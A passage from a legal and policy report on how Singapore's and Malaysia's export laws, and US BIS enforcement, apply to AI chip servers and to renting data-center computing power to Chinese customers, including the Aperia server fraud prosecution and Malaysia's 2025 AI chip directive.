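A challenger would have a better chance in a penalty case, particularly on the 50 percent test. US courts do not let an agency punish a company that had no fair warning of what a rule required. In 1995, the same Washington court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of one of its own regulations but threw out its fine against General Electric, because the company could not have predicted that reading. The Supreme Court said in 2019 that judges should not defer to an agency's new interpretation of its own rule if it comes as an unfair surprise. BIS could therefore be right about the 2023 rule and still be unable to fine a supplier for a sale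 made in 2024. But few such cases reach a judge, because companies accused of export violations usually settle.

### Power over supply

BIS can influence a data center in Johor without winning this argument. An operator with no US assets could probably ignore a US fine, since courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties, but replacing its supply of Nvidia chips would be harder. BIS can refuse licenses for the operator's next order, or put the company on the Entity List without proving that it broke any rule. BIS would not have to show that renting chips to Tencent was an in-country transfer.

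BIS has made similar threats against governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and will consider restricting imports from them, imposing new license requirements for chips and lowering their standing under US export controls. Import restrictions would affect industries unrelated to data centers, so a country's exporters could press their government to act against rentals that its law permits.

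This kind of power is weakest over an operator that wants nothing more from the United States. An operator that has just filled its data center with B300s and signed a five-year lease with a Chinese customer is in that position, at least until its machines need spare parts. To stop it, BIS would have to assert legal authority over chips that are already installed, where that authority is most doubtful.

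## What do Singapore's rules control?

Singapore's export law covers listed goods that leave or pass through the country, along with some technical information. Its criminal law punishes traders who lie to obtain goods. Singapore does not enforce the US chip controls, and its export law does not require a permit to rent out computing power. A Singapore company that ships AI servers to Johor may therefore need a US license but not a Singapore one.

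### When a company needs a permit

The main statute is the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002), in force since 2003. It covers military items and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) that a minister has put on an official list. Nobody may export these goods, tranship them or bring them in transit without a permit from Singapore Customs. Transhipped goods move from one ship or plane to another on their way between two foreign places and have no recipient in Singapore. Goods in transit stay on the ship or plane that brought them.

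Importing is not an offense under these provisions. A Singapore company that buys servers from Taiwan for its own data center in Singapore has to declare them accurately, but it does not need a strategic goods permit. If it later trucks them to Johor, that is an export and requires a permit if they are on the list.

An exporter must apply for a permit at least five working days before loading, according to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). A first offender who exports without a permit faces up to two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. Customs may instead settle a case for up to S$10,000 per offense.

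People who only arrange deals face lighter rules. A broker in Singapore must register before arranging a contract that will move certain goods from one foreign country to another. *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*, a Singapore Customs presentation (Feroz, 2025), lists five categories of these goods, all of them military items. AI servers are not among them, so a trader in Singapore can arrange for a factory in Taiwan to send AI servers directly to Malaysia without registering.

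This omission matters because sellers bill many chips to Singapore but ship them elsewhere. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent, according to Yong's Reuters report, *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*. On those figures, about nine-tenths of the sales that Nvidia billed to Singapore were for goods it shipped to other countries, where a Singapore export permit would not apply.

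The table shows what the Act requires for a server when the trader has no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction.

| What a Singapore company does | Server on the control list | Server not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Imports it for use in Singapore | No strategic goods permit | No strategic goods permit |
| Exports it to Johor | Permit | No strategic goods permit |
| Tranships it through a free trade zone, a port or airport area where goods can wait before moving on | Permit if it is on a shorter transhipment list, stays more than 45 days after arriving by sea or 21 days by air, or moves to another zone | No strategic goods permit |
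| Arranges its sale from Taiwan to Malaysia | No registration | No registration |
| Rents time on it to a company in Beijing | No permit | No permit |

Two parts of the Act come close to covering remote access. The first controls the transmission of listed technology, which includes making it available on a computer in Singapore so that someone abroad can reach it. Here "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use goods, and it includes software. A Beijing customer who rents a bare server uses the machine but receives no chip designs. If the operator also gave the customer listed software, the operator would need a permit for that software. BIS made much the same distinction in its 2009 opinion on cloud computing.

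The second place is the brokering section, which counts hiring goods as acquiring them. But that section applies only if the contract is likely to result in the goods moving from one foreign country to another, and in a remote rental the servers stay where they are.

Under the Act, a hard drive holding a finished model counts as a document, because the term covers any device that holds information. A customer who takes the drive home would need a permit only if its contents were on the list or had a link to weapons of mass destruction. The international lists that Singapore follows do not cover the weights of ordinary commercial models.

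### Are AI chips on the list?

Singapore's control list has no category for the chips that the United States controls, though some servers that contain them may fall under an older entry for fast computers. The current list, the Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025, took effect on December 1, 2025. Singapore Customs based it on two 2024 documents, the European Union's list of dual-use items and the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and related technology. The EU list combines Wassenaar's dual-use controls with those of three similar groups, which deal with nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology.

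The United States wrote entries 3A090 and 4A090, which define its controlled AI chips and servers, on its own, and none of the four groups had adopted them in the lists that Singapore used. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), issued with the trade ministry that April, also describes the controls that several countries have placed on advanced semiconductors and AI technology as "unilateral."

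The older entry measures a computer by its speed in 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind used in weather forecasting and physics. The limit is 70 trillion operations per second, weighted by processor type. An H100 performs about 34 trillion and its weighting would be 0.9, so a server with eight of them scores roughly 245 trillion, and exporting it may well require a Singapore permit. But AI training mostly uses less precise arithmetic, so a newer chip designed almost entirely for AI could be much faster at training than an H100 and still fall below the limit. The US measure, TPP, is meant to capture the performance that matters for AI.

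Traders have to compare a product's specifications with the list to find which entry applies, or ask Customs to classify it. They cannot rely on US paperwork. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* lists among common offenses the mistake of assuming that another country's license exemption applies in Singapore.

### The catch-all for weapons

An item that is not on the list still needs a permit if Customs has notified the trader, or the trader knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the item wholly or partly for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. A trader accused of having had grounds for suspicion has a defense if it made all reasonable inquiries and was satisfied with the answers.

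Singapore's catch-all control has a standard of knowledge similar to the American one, but it forbids far fewer uses. It leaves out conventional weapons, military intelligence and the training of large AI models, and it does not depend on where the customer has its headquarters. If a Singapore exporter knows that a Beijing company will use the exporter's B200 servers in Johor to build a chatbot, US rules have required a license for that sale since 2023. Singapore's catch-all does not apply, because building a chatbot is not a forbidden use.

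An exporter needs a Singapore permit if its customer designs missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. The catch-all could also affect an operator that provides software on a Singapore server, if it knows that a foreign customer is using the software for such missiles. It would not clearly apply if the operator only rented the server to that customer. The United States restricts such rentals too, when a US person provides them.

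### What traders must declare

Singapore Customs also relies on accurate paperwork, whether or not goods are on the strategic list. Its *Advisory* (October 2025) tells traders to give the brand, the model, the supplier or manufacturer, and the goods' ultimate use. They must not use generic descriptions or give a model number without a description.

With these details, a customs officer can recognize a shipment of Nvidia servers even when the exporter does not need a strategic goods permit. In the same circular, Singapore warns that it will act against companies that misdeclare goods to evade export controls "that they are subject to." That wording can include US controls, since a US-made server remains subject to the EAR after it reaches Singapore.

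The declaration does not show who will log in to the servers. An exporter could truthfully write that the servers are for a data center in Johor without identifying the tenants. Calling them office computers would be a false declaration.

### Singapore's position on other countries' controls

Singapore implements the trade sanctions that the UN Security Council imposes. Singapore Customs wrote in October 2025 that the country "does not enforce unilateral sanctions imposed by foreign jurisdictions." It added that foreign governments might still take action against businesses in Singapore, so these businesses should consider those governments' export controls.

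In its April 2025 advisory, the government also said that it "does not condone" businesses deliberately using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. Breaking a US rule is not in itself an offense in Singapore, but lying to a supplier or to Customs in order to break it can be.

Singapore's position had not changed by November 2026. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026), a Spanish-language report citing Reuters, repeats that Singapore does not apply other countries' unilateral controls but acts against fraud. The government's language has become slightly broader, however. In a statement that month, two ministries no longer limited their disapproval to "deliberate" circumvention, and they extended it from export controls to other countries' laws in general.

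Singapore can restrict trade without waiting for an international agreement. Feroz's presentation shows that Singapore's import and export regulations include limits on trade with Russia. The government imposed them after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, without an order from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act also lets the minister add any dual-use item to the control list by order, without a new law from Parliament. Leaving AI chips off the list is therefore a policy choice. If the minister added them, Customs could control shipments to Johor, but the Act would still not cover the renting of chips already there.

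The choice also affects how far Singapore can help foreign investigators. The Act lets officials pass on information they gathered under it for use in a foreign prosecution, but only if the case involves strategic goods or technology, or items that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A US investigator who wants records about unlisted AI servers would have to rely on another law or agreement.

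### The server fraud case

The best-known Singapore prosecution over AI servers follows this approach. On February 27, 2025, police charged three men with fraud. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie worked for a Singapore cloud company in the Aperia Group, and Li Ming is a Chinese national linked to the company Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors accused Wei and Woon of telling the US server makers Dell and Super Micro that the servers would go only to authorized end users, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore court sets RM3.28m bail for suspect in Nvidia fraud case* (2025). Li allegedly told Super Micro in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user.

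The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that they most likely contained items under US export controls, but that Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Prosecutors can prove that a buyer lied to a supplier without establishing where the servers ended up, so the charges are not evidence that the chips reached China.

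Accounts also differ on how the case began. Infobae, citing The Straits Times, traces it to a US inquiry into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through third parties. Shanmugam said Singapore had investigated independently after an anonymous tip. The case's connection to DeepSeek is doubtful, because Reuters withdrew its own reference to the company in June 2025 after the media report it had relied on dropped the link.

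Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) names the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus as another supplier in the case. Its main allegation is that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, told the suppliers that one of three Aperia companies would be the servers' end user. In November 2026, police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies that had bought servers from Aperia.

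| Accused | Role | First charged | Main charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | February 2025 | Fraud, money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | February 2025 | Fraud, money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | February 2025 | Fraud, fraudulent trading, abetting unauthorized access to a bank account |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | April 2026 | Fraud, money laundering |
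| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi, chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | November 2026 | 41 counts of money laundering |

Police have also charged six companies: the three in the Aperia Group, Luxuriate Your Life, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The Edge Singapore reports that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing. The fraud charges allege that the accused deceived the server makers.

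Police say Li falsely told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. Leasing is an ordinary business, and it gave a small firm a plausible reason to buy a lot of hardware. If the company had kept the servers and leased them out, his statement would have been true no matter who the customers were.

The charges against Shi extend the case to people who may never have spoken to a server maker. Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The servers were worth more than US$100 million, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, a Bulgarian summary of Singaporean coverage. Police argue that the servers were proceeds of crime because Aperia obtained them by fraud, and that the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe this. A company can therefore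 commit an offense by buying servers in Singapore that it has reason to believe were obtained by fraud, even if it tells no lies itself.

The 917 servers cost US$100 million, an average of about US$109,000 each. That is much less than a server with eight H100s usually cost at the time, so many may have held weaker chips, fewer chips or none. The authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. None of the announced charges is for exporting strategic goods without a permit, possibly because the servers fell outside the control list or the exporters had permits.

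An individual faces up to 20 years in prison for each fraud charge and up to 10 for each money laundering charge, compared with up to two years for a first offense of exporting without a permit under the strategic goods law. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they say Wei bought partly with about S$38 million in criminal proceeds, and have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

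No court has tested these allegations at trial. At the start of July 2026, the four people charged by then had not entered pleas, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money*, a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Wei's lawyer has rejected the charges. Shi and the two companies he helped run are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

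### What a fraud case cannot reach

Prosecutors in a fraud case need evidence of what the accused told the supplier, and the supplier is often abroad. In June 2025, prosecutors asked to adjourn one such case partly because police were waiting for replies from overseas parties. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore received very little information from Super Micro in a separate investigation into the cloud company Megaspeed.

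Singapore's fraud law also does not apply when nobody is deceived. Suppose that in 2025 a Singapore company truthfully told Super Micro that it would install 1,000 B200s in Johor and rent them all to a company in Beijing. If Super Micro then shipped the servers, BIS might now say that Super Micro had needed a license, but the Singapore company would not have committed fraud under Singapore law.

The November 2026 rule could bring more cases under Singapore's fraud law, even though Singapore has not changed that law. Since November 19, a server maker that wants to show it did not know of covered customers has needed evidence of the data center's customer checks, including checks on ownership. This already applies to new shipments, because the 90-day delay covers only services that data centers were already providing. A Singapore operator that conceals a Chinese tenant to get its next shipment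 would be giving a false answer to a question that suppliers had less reason to ask before November. If prosecutors could prove that the operator lied deliberately, they could bring a case much like the one they brought against Aperia.

### Data center rules

Singapore's data center rules mainly control the use of scarce land and electricity. The government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with a competition for a limited amount of capacity. Applicants had to show that their data centers would use energy efficiently and benefit Singapore's economy. In 2023, the government provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders. Chinese ownership evidently did not disqualify bidders, since the winners included a consortium of the operator AirTrunk and ByteDance, as well as GDS, the Chinese company from which DayOne later separated.

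In 2024, the government announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more data center capacity, again emphasizing energy efficiency and green power. Parliament also amended the Cybersecurity Act that year to let regulators set security requirements for major cloud and data center providers and require them to report incidents. These rules cover the safety and reliability of a service, and none appears to depend on who rents the computing power or where the customer's parent company is based.

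Data center operators in Singapore check who owns their clients because of US rules. An operator that wants to buy more controlled chips will have to satisfy its supplier about its clients' direct and indirect ownership, even though no Singapore regulator demands the information. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, in The Straits Times, says all data centers in Singapore will have to make these checks. That is slightly overstated, since an operator that has no controlled chips and wants none doesn't need to.

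The amount of computing power involved is small by regional standards, since 80 megawatts could run only about 57,000 H100s.

### Singapore's response to the November 2026 rule

According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information and Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry responded to the US announcement in a joint statement on November 17. They said they were studying the rule, discussing its scope with US officials, talking to affected companies and exploring "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies." They also said that Singapore would act against those who broke its own laws, but did not promise to enforce the US rule.

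Teo used the same phrase at a technology conference in the United States, saying the government wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to the infrastructure they need. She said about 6,000 US companies operate in Singapore and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently announced new activities there. The Straits Times' *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* reports that she also said there was still a strong basis for cooperation with Washington.

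Neither Teo nor the ministries defined "trusted access." It could mean faster licenses for companies that Singapore vouches for, an exemption like the one for US-owned companies, or a promise of fair treatment. Any of these would depend on BIS.

BIS considers Singapore's record on export controls when it reviews each license application. The Singapore government can point to its fraud prosecutions, although none of the accused in the server case has yet stood trial. It would have a stronger argument if it added AI chips to its control list, because Customs could then stop a shipment even if no one had lied about it. But if Singapore adopted the US thresholds, it would be enforcing limits that it did not help set and that Washington could change without consulting it.

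## What do Malaysia's rules control?

Malaysia's export law, like Singapore's, controls goods that leave or pass through the country. Since July 2025, Malaysia, unlike Singapore, has also required notice and a permit for AI chips above the US performance limits. But this rule applies only to chips leaving the country, so a company can bring controlled chips into Johor, install them and rent them to a customer in Beijing without a Malaysian export permit. Ministers have told data center operators to obey the November 2026 US rule, though an operator that ignores it does not break Malaysia's export law.

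### The Strategic Trade Act 2010

The main statute is the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The *FAQ* from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) traces it to a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that asked member states to control exports that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The minister decides which military and dual-use items to list, and the list includes categories for electronics and computers. Under Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), which became the Act, nobody may export or tranship a listed item, or bring one in transit, without a permit.

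MITI asks exporters to apply at least 30 days before shipping, and aims to decide within five working days of receiving a complete application. The basic permit covers one shipment and lasts up to six months. Exporters whose internal compliance programs MITI has approved can get permits that cover repeated shipments for up to two years. Officials can attach conditions to a permit and revoke it on grounds of national interest or national security. The minister alone decides what counts as national interest or national security, and no court can review the decision.

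Exporters must declare controlled items on their customs forms, and customs officers may check shipments before they leave. But according to the FAQ, Customs will let an export go ahead while officials evaluate its contents. If Customs treated AI servers this way, the servers could reach China before anyone in Malaysia had identified them.

Someone who knowingly exports a listed dual-use item without a permit faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about S$6.3 million). The maximums are half as high for people who did not know they were breaking the law. These figures were originally minimums, but Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* (2017) turned them into maximums to make the law easier on trade. The amendment also lets officials settle some offenses before prosecution for up to half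 the maximum fine, if the public prosecutor agrees.

Malaysia's prison terms are much longer than the two years a first offender faces in Singapore, but its fines do not rise with the value of the goods. For an illegal export of listed servers worth S$100 million, a Singapore court could fine the exporter S$300 million. The Malaysian limit would be about S$6.3 million per offense, which a large smuggling business could treat as an operating cost.

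### The catch-all clause

Section 12 of the Act covers items that are not on the list. A person must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting, transhipping or bringing such an item in transit if they know or have reason to believe that someone may use it for a "restricted activity," or if the authorities have told them so. Officials then decide whether the shipment may go ahead and whether it needs a permit.

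Malaysia defines a restricted activity as one that supports weapons of mass destruction or the systems that deliver them. Like Singapore's catch-all, this leaves out the training of commercial AI models. But the Malaysian definition also includes taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities. If a Chinese institute that designs nuclear warheads wanted AI servers for weather forecasting, Malaysia's rule could arguably cover the sale because of who the buyer is, while Singapore's depends on what the institute would do with the servers.

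### The AI chip directive

In 2025, MITI used section 12 to control AI chips. Its *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) is dated July 14, 2025, and took effect immediately. MITI announced it the same day in a press statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), paraphrasing the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, dates these controls to July 2026, but this is almost certainly a mistake for July 2025. The newspaper's description closely matches the title of MITI's press statement, and Reuters reported in November 2026 that Malaysia had imposed the controls "last year."

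The directive covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, some less powerful chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area, and computers that contain any of these chips. The H100's TPP is 15,832, more than three times the main threshold. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* that the definition of a chip mirrors the one in the US controls. Malaysian customs officers can therefore use the same figures as US officers, while Singaporean officers cannot.

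It is less clear when an exporter of these chips needs a permit, because MITI's press statement and directive differ. The press statement announced that "all exports, tranships and transits" of high-performance AI chips of US origin now needed a permit. The directive requires notice only from someone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to a restricted activity, meaning one involving weapons of mass destruction. But the directive is broader in one respect, because it does not mention where the chips come from.

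A trader who wants to send B200s from Johor to a Beijing company building a chatbot needs a permit under the press statement, but under the directive's wording does not even have to notify MITI. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), also reads the directive this narrowly, but adds that MITI might still expect notice for every shipment.

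The narrower reading is probably the better legal interpretation, because the directive is based on section 12, and a press statement cannot widen an act of Parliament. MITI can extend the duty to give notice to more exporters by informing a company that its chips may end up in a restricted activity. The duty then applies regardless of what the company itself suspected, but MITI would still need to identify a link with weapons of mass destruction.

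A server may also need a permit because it is on the main list. MITI's directive refers to computers that contain powerful AI chips and already meet the description of an entry on that list. The directive treats these computers as unlisted, but they seem to be strategic items, which need a permit whatever the buyer's purpose. As in Singapore, a server with eight H100s may well be one of them.

Applicants for a permit under the directive must attach the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export license from the chips' country of origin. For US chips, an applicant therefore needs BIS's approval before it can get Malaysia's. The directive does not specify what to attach if the country of origin does not require a license.

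The directive may have affected more trade than its wording covers. Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell 80 percent after Malaysia introduced the permits, though few of those servers can have had a known link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. MITI may have applied the requirement to all AI chips, or traders may have stopped shipping to avoid the risk. The fall could also have had other causes, such as US pressure on suppliers.

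MITI has also tried to involve freight forwarders, the companies that carry the goods. In October 2025, it held a workshop for them with a US State Department program on export controls. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) states that the directive created "a legal liability" for forwarders to ensure compliance. Forwarders handle the shipping documents, so they are well placed to notice a server described as office equipment. However, they have no reason to know who logs in to a server that stays in Malaysia.

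MITI said at the time that the directive would close gaps while it considered adding US AI chips to the strategic items list. In April 2026, MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* still dated the list's latest amendment June 2, 2025, six weeks before the directive. Adding the chips would settle the dispute over the permit, because every export would then need one, but it would not affect servers that never leave Malaysia.

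### Importing, installing and renting

According to MITI's FAQ, the Strategic Trade Act "does not provide control over importation activity", and the ministry cannot issue import permits under it. Other laws, such as the Customs Act, apply to imports, and importers must declare their goods accurately. But no part of the Strategic Trade Act lets MITI ask a buyer what it will do with chips it brings into Malaysia.

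The Act also has no equivalent of the US control on in-country transfers. If a Malaysian bank sells its H100s to an operator in Malaysia, or an operator replaces a local customer with one from Beijing, nothing crosses the border, so MITI has nothing to license.

| What a company in Malaysia does | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Imports B200 servers from Taiwan | Nothing |
| Sells them to another company in Malaysia | Nothing |
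| Rents time on them to a company in Beijing | Nothing |
| Exports them to a Beijing company that is building a chatbot | No notice on the directive's wording, but a permit according to MITI's press statement |
| Exports them to a company that it knows will use them to design nuclear missiles | 30 days' notice, and then a permit if MITI lets the shipment proceed |
| Arranges their sale from Taiwan to Thailand | Nothing |

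Renting out chips in a Malaysian data center is not an export under the Act, which defines exporting as taking items out of Malaysia or transmitting technology to a destination abroad. As in Singapore, an operator would need a permit to send a customer listed software, but the weights of an ordinary commercial model are not on the list. The Act can apply to a sender outside Malaysia if the transmission uses equipment in Malaysia.

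The section on technical assistance comes closest to covering a data center's services. It forbids anyone to provide instructions, training, consulting or similar help that is meant for use in connection with a restricted activity. An operator could break this rule if its engineers helped a missile designer set up simulations, but probably not if it only sold the designer computing time, unless a court took "technical assistance" to include access to a machine. Neither case resembles the commercial rentals by ByteDance and Tencent.

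On November 12, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, answered reporters' questions about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed. If the company bought GPUs for use in its own data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use," as AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports. He wanted to ensure that chips under US restrictions came into Malaysia for domestic use and did not leave again. A chip in Johor that serves customers in Beijing meets that test, because the chip stays in Malaysia and only its output leaves.

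Six days later, Johari said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that data center tenants had traded or re-exported chips in violation of US rules. According to CNA, he wanted to know who had done so and to see the manifests they had submitted, adding "We cannot simply accuse." A manifest lists the cargo on a ship, plane or truck, so it can help prove that servers left Malaysia for China. A rental instead produces contracts, invoices and login records, and Malaysia has no export offense that covers rentals.

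### What Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose

Malaysia plans to collect more information about data centers by law. Johari said on November 12 that companies planning to build them would have to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of GPUs they would bring in. The disclosures will also cover electricity consumption. In a later written reply to the Malaysian newspaper The Star, which The Straits Times republished, he said the requirement would apply only to GPUs under US export controls. An operator would not have to declare Huawei chips, for instance, and a change in the US limits would also change what Malaysian operators have to report.

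Counting chips would not show who uses them. An operator that declares 1,000 B200s has 36 million TPP, three times the US limit for covered companies, but it needs a US end-use license only if those companies have access to more than a third of the chips. Electricity use would not show this either, because a hall of ordinary web servers can draw as much power as enough B200s to exceed the limit.

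Johari acknowledged in the same reply that MITI does not yet have details from operators about their China-based customers. He said MITI would collect customer information "on an ongoing basis" under the new disclosure requirements. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that the lack of data was understandable because Malaysia had never required operators to provide it and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

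Tan thinks the problem is particularly serious in colocation. A landlord usually knows only its tenant, which may sell computing time to others, so the landlord could truthfully report a Singapore tenant without knowing that most of the tenant's customers are in Beijing. A law that required only building owners to report would therefore miss many users. The law would have to cover whoever sells access to the servers, and probably resellers too.

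Tan recommends a confidential reporting system that would let officials identify the affected data centers without exposing commercially sensitive information. Confidentiality might also make operators more willing to cooperate, though they would have to consider whether Malaysia would share their reports with the United States.

The Digital Ministry is drafting a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which it expects to bring to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. The disclosure requirements may be part of this bill or come separately through MITI. The government has not published the terms, and nothing announced so far would require an operator to get permission before renting chips to a foreign customer.

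The bill will almost certainly come too late for the first US deadline. Existing services above the limit need a US license by February 17, 2027, so many Malaysian operators must find out who their Chinese customers are within weeks. BIS will receive that information in license applications. Until the Malaysian law takes effect, BIS may know more than MITI about who uses data centers in Johor.

### Malaysia's response to the November 2026 rule

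Malaysia went further than Singapore in telling companies to obey the US rule. On November 18, the day before the rule took effect, Johari said data center operators should comply with it. He said the rule would give investors "clear direction," but that Malaysia needed clarification on licensing and on services that data centers provide to third parties. The main change in the rule is how it treats such services.

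MITI was talking to the US embassy and trade representatives, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Johari said MITI would notify all 117 approved data center projects, some still under construction, once Washington officially communicated the requirements. He later told The Star that MITI had not yet issued an official notice because it was still waiting for clarification, but that operators should note that the rule was already in force. An operator that waits for MITI's notice before checking its customers will lose part of its 90 days.

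Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, told Bloomberg on November 25 that "We will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that he expected the two governments to find common ground. He may have meant that Malaysian companies will follow US rules because they want US chips, or that Malaysia will enforce those rules itself. Neither minister has announced a Malaysian penalty for an operator that rents chips to a Chinese company without a US license.

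Malaysia's one commitment that directly concerns services came after the United States blacklisted several companies in the region, including some in Malaysia. The government pledged to tell data center operators not to host these companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The Strategic Trade Act gives little support for such an instruction. It lets the minister designate a "prohibited end-user," but this only bans exports, transhipments and transit to that company. The government may have other ways to enforce the instruction, such as conditions on investment approvals, or it may be relying on operators to follow its advice.

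### The trade agreement with the United States

Malaysia has signed an agreement that would commit it to following US export controls, but the agreement is not in force. The two governments signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on October 26, 2025, mainly to settle tariffs. Under Article 5.2 of the text on the trade ministry's website (MITI, *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*), Malaysia "shall, through its domestic regulatory process," cooperate with the United States on sensitive technology and "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States." It would also have to ensure that its companies do not undermine those controls, and cooperate to restrict their dealings with companies on the Entity List.

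The Malaysian government plays down this article in MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which describes it as "merely" stating that the two countries will cooperate, with Malaysian law governing how. *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (Yin, 2025), a commentary from the Khazanah Research Institute in Kuala Lumpur, concludes that the agreement imposes obligations on export controls. The article's wording supports Yin's conclusion. Its reference to Malaysia's regulatory process lets Malaysia choose which law to use, but "shall" and "all" leave little doubt that Malaysia would have to act.

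Whether the article would cover remote access is less clear. The phrase "in force" could refer to the US controls that existed when the two countries signed, or to any that apply at a given time. Only the second reading would include the November 2026 rule. Under that reading, Malaysia would probably have to change its law, because the US rule covers imports and changes of use within the country and the Strategic Trade Act does not.

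Under Article 7.2, the agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In February 2026, MITI said Malaysia had not yet ratified it, citing developments in the United States, where the Supreme Court had ruled against the tariffs that the agreement was meant to limit. In July, Johari said the government would consult members of parliament before deciding, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). In late November, an economist quoted in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* described the agreement as still unratified. Even if the governments exchanged notices in early December, the 60 days would not end until early February 2027.

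The agreement still matters in negotiations. In late November, the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on Malaysian goods, and Johari replied that the total must not exceed the agreement's 19 percent. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reports that the US is considering rates of up to 25 percent if it is dissatisfied with Malaysia's commitments under the agreement. The tariff investigation concerns excess manufacturing capacity, not chips. But Malaysia will find it difficult to claim the agreement's tariff limit while treating the export control clause as not yet in effect.

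## How has the United States enforced its controls in Southeast Asia?

Until November 2026, US enforcement in Southeast Asia mainly concerned servers that left the region for China. Renting out the servers that stayed was generally legal, so BIS had little to enforce against their operators. Its record on smuggling was uneven. In October 2026, a broker pleaded guilty in a scheme that prosecutors say sent at least $510 million worth of AI servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. But BIS did not add Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company it had been investigating since 2024, to the Entity List until November 23, 2026. The delay led to an open quarrel between the Treasury and Commerce departments, during which BIS issued its rule on remote access.

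### Five enforcement tools

BIS can inspect goods after shipment, warn a company privately, blacklist it or fine it. Its agents also investigate criminal cases, which the Justice Department prosecutes.

| Tool | What it does | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|
| Check after shipment | An officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be | At least three visits to Southeast Asian buyers of AI servers, in September 2024, June 2025 and December 2025 |
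| "Is informed" letter | BIS tells a company that it needs a license for certain goods or customers | No public count |
| Entity List | Sellers need a license, which BIS usually refuses, to supply the listed company | No additions worldwide between October 2025 and November 23, 2026, when BIS added seven companies |
| Civil penalty | BIS fines the violator, by up to twice the value of the transaction | $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, worldwide |
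| Criminal case | The Justice Department prosecutes individuals or companies | 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025 |

BIS first restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through an "is informed" letter to the company in August 2022, weeks before it published a rule. The public usually learns of such a letter only if the recipient discloses it, as Nvidia did. BIS may therefore have used letters to stop sales to data centers in Malaysia or Thailand without the public knowing.

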